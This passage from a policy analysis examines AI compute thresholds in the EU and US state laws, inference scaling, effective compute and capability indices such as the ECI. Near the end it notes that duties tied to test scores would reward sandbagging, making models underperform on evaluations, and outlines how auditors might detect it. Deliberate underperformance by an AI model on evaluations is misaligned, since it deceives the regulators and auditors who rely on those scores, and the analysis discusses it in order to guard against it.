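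This reply answers Hooker's point about imprecision better than her point about change over time. Transformer assumes that new dangerous abilities will appear first in the models trained with the most compute, and proposes a threshold that rises slowly as larger models turn out to be safe. It does not settle whether thresholds should eventually fall as dangerous abilities spread to smaller models. Anthropic and Sacks disagree about that question.

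If McCandlish's claim holds for Anthropic's strongest models, 10^26 is no longer even roughly the right threshold. Lowering it to 10^25 would restore the filter for a while. If a capability takes 5 × 10^25 FLOP today, a follower could reproduce it with less than 10^25 in about a year and a half if algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, or in a little over eight months if it improves 10× a year. California's lawmakers would then have to act again. The California Department of Technology reviews the definition each year, but for now it can only recommend that they do so.

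The threshold also has to impose little burden on developers it covers by mistake, but AB 1 would lower the threshold and add heavier duties at the same time. The bill's $100 million spending test would exempt small companies from the most expensive of those duties. But it would also exempt a small company that trains a dangerous model cheaply from the embedded evaluators, and falling compute requirements make such a company more likely every year.

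## What does inference scaling do to rules that count only training?

The compute thresholds in the EU AI Act and the American state laws do not count inference scaling, which means using more compute on each task once a model is finished. Inference scaling became central to AI development in late 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. It gives a model below a threshold another way to perform like one above it, although whoever runs the model has to pay for the extra compute on every task.

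### How extra compute improves an answer

The simplest method is to let the model write more before it answers. Writing 30,000 tokens of working takes about 30 times as much compute as writing 1,000. The model can use the extra text to divide a problem into steps, check them and correct mistakes. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, compared pre-training to an employee's education and inference to the time the employee gets to do the job.

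A developer can also have the model make many attempts and keep the best one. If a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

Making many attempts at a problem helps only if there is a way to tell which attempt is right. Software can run a program against tests or check a formal proof, so more attempts nearly always help with these tasks. Choosing the best of 100 medical opinions is much harder, and mistakes in choosing limit how much further attempts can help.

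Agents, models that act through tools such as a web browser or a command line, combine both methods. One agent can divide a task among several others, which search for information, write code and test it. Caparelli Piochi points out in *The Inference Gap*, a poster from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, that a single task can involve hundreds of calls to a model, each with its own long reasoning.

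### Where the gains flatten

Scores on reasoning tests tend to rise with the logarithm of inference compute. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* finds that a hundredfold increase commonly takes a model from about 20% to about 80%. That is about 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase, so the second 30 points require ten times as much additional compute as the first.

Many curves flatten well before 100%. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with unusually large inference budgets. The models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and a summary replaced the earlier text when it grew too long. The table shows the average gain on five of the benchmarks from increasing the budget from its usual size to the largest tested.

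| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Largest budget | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |

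The two software benchmarks already had large budgets, so their small gains come from less than a doubling of the budget. HealthBench is a better example of a real plateau. The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems and varied widely between models. In half of the runs, the software gave the model feedback on whether each answer was correct, which a real user often can't do. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it.

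Cyberattacks are the most worrying case, because an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked. McFadyen and colleagues compared ten models on short hacking challenges, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. In a separate test that simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network, AISI found gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no plateau. The average run at 50 million tokens cost only about $10, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

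Newer models also gain more from a large token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures cyber tasks by the hours of work they take a skilled human. The length of task that the best recent models complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million.

### How much inference replaces a tenfold cut in training

*Trading off compute in training and inference*, a 2023 Epoch AI report by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, estimates that for most language tasks a developer could cut training compute tenfold and keep the same performance by using 10 to 100 times more compute per answer. For AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that wrote many candidate programs and selected among them, the same cut required about 30 times more. The report predates the first reasoning models.

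Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, turned results like these into a rule of thumb, which can be written as

equivalent training compute = actual training compute × (increase in inference compute)^0.7

To make up for a tenfold cut in training, the increase in inference must therefore be 10^(1/0.7), or about 27-fold.

Suppose a developer wants the performance of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, but trains one with 10^25 and makes up the difference with 27 times more inference. The smaller model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and normally writes 10,000 tokens per task, which takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP. The extra inference raises this to 5.4 × 10^16 FLOP per task. The developer has saved 9 × 10^25 FLOP in training, which equals the extra inference on about 1.7 billion tasks. A company that handles a billion requests a day would use up that saving within two days,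 while someone who wants a few thousand excellent answers would use only a tiny fraction of it.

There are also limits to how much training extra inference can replace. Villalobos and Atkinson thought that a single technique could typically make up for about a tenfold difference in training compute, and a combination of techniques for a hundredfold or thousandfold difference. They expected more only on tasks where answers are easy to check and failure does little harm, where 100,000 to a million times more inference might replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training. They had low confidence in this estimate because it went far beyond their data, and in one set of mathematics results further attempts eventually stopped helping. But they named hacking as a practical task where it might apply.

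A newer estimate is broadly similar. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared public results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens for the whole test, while models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. The paper gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but the two token counts differ only about 14-fold. The difference in inference compute may be smaller still, because smaller models use fewer operations per token. However, the models also differ in their methods and data, and most of the training figures for closed models are outside estimates.

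### How much recent progress came from inference

Reasoning models get their ability from a short stage of reinforcement learning and use it by writing much more text. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate the contribution of the training from that of the extra text by comparing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was its starting point.

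Ord plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores against the number of tokens it generated and drew a line through them. He then measured how far the older model fell below that line at its own token count, which gives the gain from reinforcement learning when both models use the same number of tokens. The rest of the improvement came from reasoning for longer, up to 30 times longer on the mathematics test MATH.

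| Benchmark | Gain at equal inference | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg earlier used the same data to attribute about half of the gain to reinforcement learning and half to longer output. They used Sonnet 3.7 with reasoning off to measure the effect of reinforcement learning alone, but it still wrote about twice as much as the older model. Ord's correction is sensible, though it covers one pair of models and three tests on which reasoning helps a lot. The shares are also easy to misread, because the older model could not have made good use of 30 times more text without the reinforcement learning.

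Ord estimates that reinforcement learning added about 1% to the training compute of the first reasoning models. A regulator who looked only at the training FLOP count would therefore have seen almost no difference between a model and its much more capable successor.

That changed as companies scaled up reinforcement learning. A chart in xAI's launch video for Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that this stage had used about as much compute as pre-training. Ord thinks the returns are poor. From charts that OpenAI published for o1 and o3, he estimates that developers need 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the o1 chart had no numbers on its horizontal axis, that there are few data points, and that better training methods can make the curve much steeper. Ord's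 estimate is therefore uncertain, but Epoch AI agrees that for tasks within a model's reach, more inference is often the more efficient choice.

### Ord's argument about deployed models

Ord considers a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, and then run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute. By his rule of thumb, this improves performance as much as increasing training compute by a factor of 10,000^0.7, or about 630. The model then performs like one trained with roughly 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. That is above both the European and American thresholds, but the model's legal status does not change.

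Cost limits how widely anyone can use such a model. Chips that could normally run a million copies can run only 100 at this setting. Ord therefore expects inference scaling to soften the initial impact of very capable systems, which might at first cost more than the people they could replace. Stolen or openly published weights would also be worth less to anyone who wanted to serve many users, because they would still have to pay to run the model.

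The same limit offers little protection against a person with only a few tasks. Ord gives the example of someone seeking the information needed to obtain chemical or biological weapons, who could spend a large inference budget on a handful of questions. More models would then be good enough for that purpose, including some that nobody was required to test.

The cost barrier also falls with time. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. For example, to score about 27% on FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed 5 million in December. GPT-5.2 had a higher price per token, so the cost fell threefold over those eight months. At 5- to 10-fold a year, a task that costs 10,000 times too much today would become affordable in four to six years. Ruiloba Portilla found a median fall of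 73-fold a year on a broad index of benchmarks. A weighted average of the same trends was 27-fold or 32,000-fold, depending on whether it included one capability level distorted by the expensive o1.

In February 2025, Ord wrote that inference scaling threatened to break the whole approach of training-compute thresholds. By October, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) said only that it complicated them. Models with large training runs also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be among those trained with the most compute. This is a good argument for thresholds meant to find the leading models, but not for thresholds meant to catch every model with a dangerous ability.

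### Do plateaus still limit the danger?

Ord raised the main objection to his own example, which is that a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times its usual compute might waste most of it because many techniques stop helping at some point. But he added that companies were quickly finding ways to use more compute, since o3 had benefited from 10,000 times as much as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model.

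Ruiloba Portilla's data support the objection for tests made up of separate questions. In every half-year period, scores levelled off or fell beyond a certain number of tokens, and models trained with more compute scored higher at any given token budget. OpenAI released two open models together, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one took nine times as much training compute, and on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from the same proportional increase in tokens. On hard tasks like these, extra inference seems to add to the advantage of a large training run instead of replacing it. But the analysis leaves out repeated attempts with selection, which Villalobos and Atkinson expected to save the most training compute.

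The objection is much weaker for agents working on long tasks. AISI reports that older models plateaued early on its cyber tests because they lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. Models released since November 2025 can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators normally allow. McFadyen and colleagues found a similar pattern on FrontierMath, where the two oldest models stopped improving first.

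These newer models are not small, so the results don't prove that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could do the same. But some of them may be below the American threshold. AISI's tests included Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and Sam McCandlish has said that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP.

Plateaus therefore still count against Ord's extreme example, in which inference replaces a thousandfold difference in training, but they offer little reassurance about models just below a threshold. By Ord's rule of thumb, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP needs only 2.7 times more inference to match one trained with 10^26, and nearly every reasoning model can use that much.

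### Inference as part of training

A developer can also use inference to improve its models. For instance, a reasoning model might write thousands of proofs and programs, and software could check them and add the correct ones to the next model's training data. Ord expects this mainly to revive growth in pre-training, if a shortage of good text has been slowing it. The larger training runs that followed would still count towards a threshold.

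Repeating the process could have a bigger effect. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, began with an untrained network. Two copies of it played each other, using thousands of calls to the network to search through possible moves before each turn. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the results of that search, so it could choose better moves without searching. Each improved network made the next round of searches stronger. Ord calculates that there were about 1,160 rounds, based on 29 million games in total and 25,000 per round.

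After 40 days the program had a rating of 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Even without search it reached 3,055, a professional level. Ord calls this process iterated distillation and amplification. If it worked for language models, it would remove the cost barrier, because the final model would keep the benefit of all that inference without repeating it for each user.

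Nobody outside the companies knows whether the process works. A computer can check who won a game of Go, but most language tasks have no such automatic check, and Ord lists several ways the process could stall. Ruiloba Portilla argues that conditions have become more favourable because inference is cheaper and developers now train smaller models on more data. But both trends could equally come from developers wanting to serve customers cheaply.

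The effects on regulation are mixed too. Inference used in this way counts towards the European threshold, so the improved model is more likely to be covered. But Ord notes that oversight begins only when a company places the model on the EU market. Until then, the company could use an increasingly capable model internally without the public or policymakers knowing how far it had advanced.

### What counts when reinforcement learning is mostly inference

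Reinforcement learning makes training hard to separate from inference. The model generates many attempts at a problem, software or another model grades them, and the training software then adjusts the parameters. Generating the attempts is the same operation as answering a customer, and it can take more compute than adjusting the parameters if the developer discards most of the attempts.

A hypothetical model uses 400 billion parameters for each token and has already had 8 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training. During reinforcement learning it generates 25 trillion tokens, and the developer uses a tenth of them to update the parameters.

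| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | given | 8.0 × 10^25 |
| Writing the attempts | 2 × (400 × 10^9) × (25 × 10^12) | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| Adjusting the parameters | 6 × (400 × 10^9) × (2.5 × 10^12) | 0.6 × 10^25 |

The total is 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP, just above the American threshold. Without the attempts, the total is 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model is not a frontier model under the state laws.

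SB 53, as the California Legislature passed it, counts computing for reinforcement learning toward a total that Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as cumulative. Computing "for" reinforcement learning most naturally includes generating the model's attempts, since without them there is nothing to reward. But the definition does not specify this, and a developer close to the threshold could argue that only the computing used to adjust the model counts as training.

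The European Commission's guidelines leave less room for that argument. They already count discarded samples of private synthetic data, and the same reasoning should apply to failed attempts in reinforcement learning. An industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, calls for removing the synthetic-data requirement because developers are unlikely to put an entire generated dataset into the final training run. That is a fair complaint about record-keeping for pre-training, but it is less persuasive for reinforcement learning, where failures help determine which attempts to reward.

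Even the broader European count excludes inference after training. Compute used for customers' requests, a long cyber operation by an agent or a company's internal use of its own finished model doesn't count unless the output goes into training a model.

### Testing at higher budgets and counting post-training

Caparelli Piochi argues that inference has opened three gaps in current rules. Models below the training-compute threshold can match frontier models, tests at a fixed inference budget miss what a model can do with a larger one, and auditors often cannot see a model's reasoning or trust that it shows how the model reached its answer. The poster's example of the first gap is DeepSeek's R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 while staying below the European threshold. This is weak evidence that inference opened the gap, because o1 also reasons at length. More efficient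 training, and perhaps distillation, better explain the difference in training compute between the two models.

The proposed reforms would require developers to

- declare the largest reasoning budget that users can set for each call, with signed specifications and logs that auditors can check;
- test for dangerous capabilities at the largest budget available in deployment;
- record full reasoning traces in high-risk uses and give auditors access on request.

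Testing at larger inference budgets is the reform best supported by evidence. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to change a judgement about its risk. AISI now tests at several budgets and is looking for ways to predict the results of large runs from smaller ones. The EU's code of practice already requires developers of the most advanced models to take inference compute into account, according to Ord, so this reform would mainly make an existing duty more precise.

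A declared limit for each call would achieve less, since an agent can make hundreds of calls and a user can run many agents at once. Caparelli Piochi acknowledges that for open-weight models, which anyone can run with any budget, developers could only publish the information with the model. These reforms alone also would not cover a model below the threshold. The poster suggests adding them to the EU's code of practice, whose safety duties apply to models with systemic risk, so the Commission would first have to designate the model on other grounds.

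*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of performance, because developers can trade it against training. Ord objects that whether a model crosses a threshold would then depend on how people use it, while existing thresholds are meant to identify dangerous models regardless of use. One customer's very long task could cause a previously exempt model to be regulated.

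Defenders of training thresholds can reply more simply that post-training compute should count too. A model usually needs reinforcement learning before it can benefit from long reasoning, and developers can measure that compute before release. The state laws already include it. This argument has become stronger as post-training has grown. If a developer uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training reaches 1.2 × 10^26 in total and exceeds the American threshold.

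But adding the stages together counts a FLOP of reinforcement learning the same as a FLOP of pre-training, though their effects can be very different. For the first reasoning models, an extra 1% of training compute allowed 30 times more inference. Such a change would show up more clearly under a separate limit for post-training. Ord has suggested a lower threshold for models prepared for heavy inference, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, proposes banning post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP.

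If post-training made up about 20% of R1's compute, it took around 8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times MIRI's limit. Distillation would be much harder to catch, because DeepSeek's fine-tuning of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model took less than 1% of the limit.

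## Would effective compute be a better measure?

Effective compute is the training compute that a developer would have needed to build an equally capable model with a fixed set of older methods:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain over the reference methods

A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, using methods eight times as efficient as the reference, has an effective compute of 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Its physical training compute is half the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A law that set the same threshold in effective FLOP would cover the model, because its effective compute is four times the threshold.

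Under such a law, this developer would have duties starting at 1.25 × 10^25 physical FLOP, while a developer still using the reference methods could use up to 10^26 without them. A schedule that lowered the physical threshold would treat the two alike, even though the first can build a more capable model with the same chips.

### Reading the gain off a scaling curve

To measure a new model's effective compute, a developer trains models of different sizes with the reference methods and fits a curve of their loss against training compute. The new model's effective compute is the amount of compute at which the curve reaches the new model's loss. Epoch AI draws the efficiency gain as the horizontal distance between two curves, one for the older methods and one for the newer.

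Suppose the reference methods follow the scaling law used in *Meek Models*, where the loss is 1.7 + 1,070 × (training compute)^(−0.155). Solving for compute gives

effective compute = (1,070 ÷ (loss − 1.7))^(1/0.155)

With 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the reference methods would reach a loss of about 1.811. If the new model reaches 1.7805 with the same compute, its effective compute is about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, an eightfold gain. But the two losses differ by less than 2%, so the measurement has to be very precise. If the developer measured 1.7905 instead, the model's effective compute would be 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, less than half as much.

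The curve is another source of error. Developers have to extend it from much smaller runs, because nobody would train an outdated model with 4 × 10^26 FLOP just to check the comparison. If the largest of these runs used 10^22 FLOP, and the exponent beyond that point were 0.150 instead of 0.155, the effective compute would be 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 4 × 10^26.

### How AI companies have used it

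Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Its first version, from September 2023, required new tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months. The tests also had to include a buffer large enough to give warning before a model with six times the effective compute could reach a dangerous level. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published that December, called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled.

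These rules only required comparing two models from the same company, which had the records for both. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace, a fourfold increase takes between seven and eight months and a doubling takes just under four.

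Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the fourfold trigger but replaced the three-month interval with six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Anthropic had found that testing every three months pushed its teams to prioritize frequency over thoroughness. Version 2.0 also dropped the sixfold buffer. In the policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It relied on rough predictions instead, and warned that quantitative ones might become necessary later.

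That failure matters for any rule based on effective compute, because a developer may know that its next model will have six times the effective compute of the last one without being able to tell whether it will have a particular dangerous ability.

In March 2025, version 2.1 added a separate threshold for AI that could dramatically accelerate "the rate of effective scaling". Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect in July and was still current in December, has no fourfold trigger. The company instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also separately analyses any model it releases and judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it analyses that model within 30 days. Anthropic explains that AI is developing too fast for it to specify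 in advance which tests will show that a model has become dangerous. OpenAI had dropped its own multiple in April 2025, when it extended its framework to any release with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold.

Anthropic's policy now uses effective compute only as an illustration. One threshold concerns AI that doubles the rate of AI progress. In a footnote, Anthropic explains that if effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, doubling the rate means growth of about 81-fold in a year. Anthropic revised the definition of this threshold in April and July 2026, and admits that the threshold has been hard to put into practice.

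The replacement gives the company more room for judgement and outsiders less to check. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside evaluator's review of the February 2026 Risk Report, found that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work. The company therefore based its assessment mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. In the August report, according to Webull, Anthropic still judged that AI had not doubled the speed of its research, but with less confidence, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. A fourfold trigger would have fixed when the company had to make this assessment, though it would not have settled the answer either.

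### Why it is hard to put into law

Company frameworks of this kind helped shape the laws in California, New York and the EU, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out. But all three laws set their thresholds in physical FLOP.

A legal definition of effective compute would need a more specific reference than "the methods of 2023", because developers in 2023 used different designs, data and settings. If the legislature chose a reference four times as efficient as the one in the opening example, the model's effective compute would fall from 4 × 10^26 to 10^26 without any change to the model. A developer could also lower its own figure by tuning the reference models unusually well, which would make its new methods look like a smaller improvement. The law would probably have to specify the code, training data and test text, and regulators would have to replace them as they went out of date.

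The gain also depends on the size of the training run. Epoch AI notes that a new method can make the scaling curve steeper, as the transformer did relative to the LSTM, although the simple picture assumes parallel curves. Small experiments would then understate the gain for a frontier model. A regulator could require larger reference runs, but these would raise compliance costs and still involve some extrapolation.

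Measuring effective compute by loss can also miss gains from post-training. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's reasoning without making it much better at predicting ordinary text, so a reasoning model may have nearly the same loss as its predecessor. Ho and Berg's tenfold estimate for reasoning models implies that a model with an effective compute of 5 × 10^25 measured by loss could have 5 × 10^26 measured by test scores. Anthropic's early policy dealt with this by setting a time limit alongside the compute trigger.

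If regulators used test scores to calculate effective compute, they would also have to specify how many tokens the model could use, because scores can change with extra inference.

Finally, outsiders can't verify effective compute from chip records, which don't show how efficient the developer's methods were. An auditor would need the training code, the data and the results of small experiments, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Under Anthropic's policy, external reviewers can see nearly unredacted Risk Reports but can't disclose details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. Similar rules could protect the evidence for effective compute, though the public would then have to trust the auditor.

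These problems are more serious for a threshold that determines whether a company has legal duties than for one that sets when an already regulated company must test again. An error of a factor of two would make the regulated company's next test a few months early or late, but it could let a company that should be regulated escape the law altogether.

### Measuring capability directly

A regulator could avoid the conversion into FLOP by using test results themselves. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single number, using the statistical approach of the Rosetta Stone paper. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

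score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope describes how steeply scores rise with capability around that point. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4 in the index. If a model's capability improved from 140 to 150, its expected score would rise from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

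Each model's capability is the same number in every equation, so Epoch AI can compare models that took different tests. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores are neither very high nor very low. The calculation doesn't use training compute, so the index reflects gains from better data, distillation and reinforcement learning. It also reflects the benefits of longer reasoning, to the extent that the tests allowed it.

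The scale has no natural zero or maximum. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and its *FAQ* warns that these reference points may change. Epoch AI also changed its statistical method in 2026, as *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains. Such changes are reasonable in research, but they should not alter a company's duties. A statute would need to specify a version of the index or make a regulator responsible for updating it. The regulator might also want to run the index itself, since Epoch AI's *Overview* says that Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the underlying paper and helped write it.

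Uncertainty in the scores would cause disputes near any threshold. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 a score of 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3. A threshold of 146 would cover o3 but not Gemini 2.5 Pro, although both intervals include 146. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so an interval of three to five points equals roughly three to four months of progress.

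A single overall score can also be a poor guide to the specific ability a regulator cares about. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better on a software benchmark than their general capability predicted, and worse on a test of identifying where images were taken. Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. A model with a modest overall score could be unusually good at cyberattacks or biology, and a specialised protein model might have too few relevant scores to appear on the index. For a rule about one dangerous ability, a test of that ability is a better trigger than a general index.

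### Duties tied to a score

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes using an index to adjust limits on AI development. Companies would have to devote minimum shares of their compute to serving outside customers (perhaps 70%) and to published safety research (perhaps 25%). A regulator would track capabilities with something like the ECI and change these shares if progress was too fast or too slow. The group also considers banning models above a certain ECI score from helping with AI research, but it prefers a simpler rule that would allow only models trained at least nine months earlier to help, because an auditor could check this from the training date.

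The pseudonymous blogger ptd (2026) makes a more specific proposal in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*. The 25% comes from the share of nuclear plants' capital costs that goes into safety. To choose the score, ptd compares the $700 billion in damage from Chernobyl with the roughly $3 billion to $6 billion attributed to a 2026 AI-assisted hack, which happened when the best public model scored 169. Chernobyl's damage was about seven or eight doublings higher, so if every 5 points doubled the danger, models would reach that level at a score of about 205.

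The 5 points come from an observation at the index's launch, when a gain of that size went with a doubling in the length of tasks models could complete. That relationship doesn't show that the expected damage also doubles, and ptd acknowledges that the assumption is heavily simplified. The number is at best a starting point for negotiation. At 14 points a year, the frontier would take about two and a half years to rise from 169 to 205.

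Even when the scores are available, much can depend on how they are analyzed. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used its own version of the index to check whether AI progress had accelerated. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, reports that progress sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.28, depending on where Anthropic placed the break in the trend. The policy's threshold is a doubling, so the choice of break could decide whether this part of the test was met. Anthropic would also have to find it plausible that AI, rather than extra staff or chips, caused most of the acceleration.

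### Prediction and gaming

| Measure | What a developer knows before training | How it could get a lower number |
|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | A close estimate from the training plan | Train with less compute, or use distillation or more inference |
| Effective compute | A rough estimate, if gains in small runs hold at full size | Choose a stronger reference or understate the gain |
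| Capability index | A forecast with wide uncertainty | Make the model do badly on the tests |

An index gives the least advance warning. A rule that has to take effect during training could not wait for the actual score, though forecasts from a company's earlier models and tests of partly trained versions could help. An index also cannot be used to choose which models to test, because calculating the score requires the test results. A compute threshold or another easily applied filter would still have to select them first.

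Legal duties tied to a high score would also give companies a reason to sandbag, which means making their models underperform on the tests. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could often detect sandbagging by fine-tuning a model on the relevant tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, and by using AI to search the company's training work for signs of it. It also recommends private benchmarks. These measures require deep access to the company, whereas a basic check of physical compute needs only chip records.

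Effective compute is easier to predict than an index score but also easier to manipulate, since a developer can lower the figure without changing the model or its test results. It is therefore more useful for scheduling tests at companies the law already covers, with an auditor checking the calculation, than for deciding which companies to cover. Capability scores are better suited to decisions made after a model exists, such as clearing a harmless model above the physical compute threshold or helping the European Commission designate a capable model below it.

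## Can a compute threshold be made to adjust itself?

A legislature can write into the law a formula for adjusting the compute threshold, or it can let an official adjust it. An indexed threshold falls on a schedule as training becomes more efficient, so that it keeps tracking a fixed level of capability. A frontier-relative threshold tracks the leading developers by staying at a set fraction of the largest training run so far. As long as efficiency and training budgets both grow, the indexed threshold falls while the frontier-relative one rises.

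### Falling with efficiency or rising with the frontier

After t years, an indexed threshold that starts at 10^26 FLOP has fallen to

threshold = 10^26 ÷ g^t

where g is the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. A frontier-relative threshold might be a tenth of the largest run. If that run is now 10^27 FLOP, the figure EconoTimes gives for leading models, this threshold also starts at 10^26. The table assumes that the largest run then grows fivefold a year.

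| Years from now | Indexed at 3× a year | Indexed at 10× a year | A tenth of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^28 |

By the third year, the frontier-relative threshold is about 3,400 times the 3× index. If efficiency improves 3× a year, a developer that stays just below the frontier-relative threshold, and so has no duties, could by then train a model that would take 3.4 × 10^29 FLOP with today's methods. That is about 340 times the compute used in today's largest run.

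The indexed threshold would cover that model, along with many harmless ones. If it falls tenfold each year, it reaches 10^23 FLOP in three years. A run of that size costs about $70,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices, so many university laboratories could afford one. An index therefore suits a rule about a particular dangerous ability, provided regulators can clear harmless models quickly. For a rule meant for the 10 or 20 most advanced models, a frontier-relative threshold is a better fit.

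An index also depends on the right g. After three years, the threshold would be 37 times too high if a statute sets g at 3× and the true rate is 10×, or about 240 times too low if it sets g at 10× and the true rate is 1.6×. Published estimates cover that whole range, so any index would need regular correction.

The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 tried to avoid choosing a rate. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and also any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to match a 10^26-FLOP model from 2024 on common benchmarks. According to LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the second test was meant to "future-proof" the bill against better algorithms. But each developer would have had to work out the equivalent compute. After two and a half years, it would be about 3 × 10^25 FLOP if algorithmic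 efficiency improved 1.6× a year, 6 × 10^24 at 3× and 3 × 10^23 at 10×, so developers' estimates of the threshold could have differed a hundredfold.

After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced this test with a minimum training cost of $100 million. LawAI points out that the original test had widened the law but its replacement narrowed it, because a model now had to meet both tests instead of either one.

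### How many models a frontier-relative threshold would cover

Kumar and Manning forecast how many new models each year would fall within 0.5, 1 and 1.5 orders of magnitude of the largest run, meaning they would use at least about a third, a tenth or a thirty-second of its compute. The table gives the median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Threshold as a share of the largest run | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
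|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1/3 | 16 (11–21) | 6 (3–14) | 7 (2–16) | 8 (3–15) | 8 (3–17) |
| 1/10 | 31 (23–39) | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |
| About 1/32 | 46 (36–60) | 20 (12–39) | 22 (11–46) | 24 (11–50) | 23 (11–55) |

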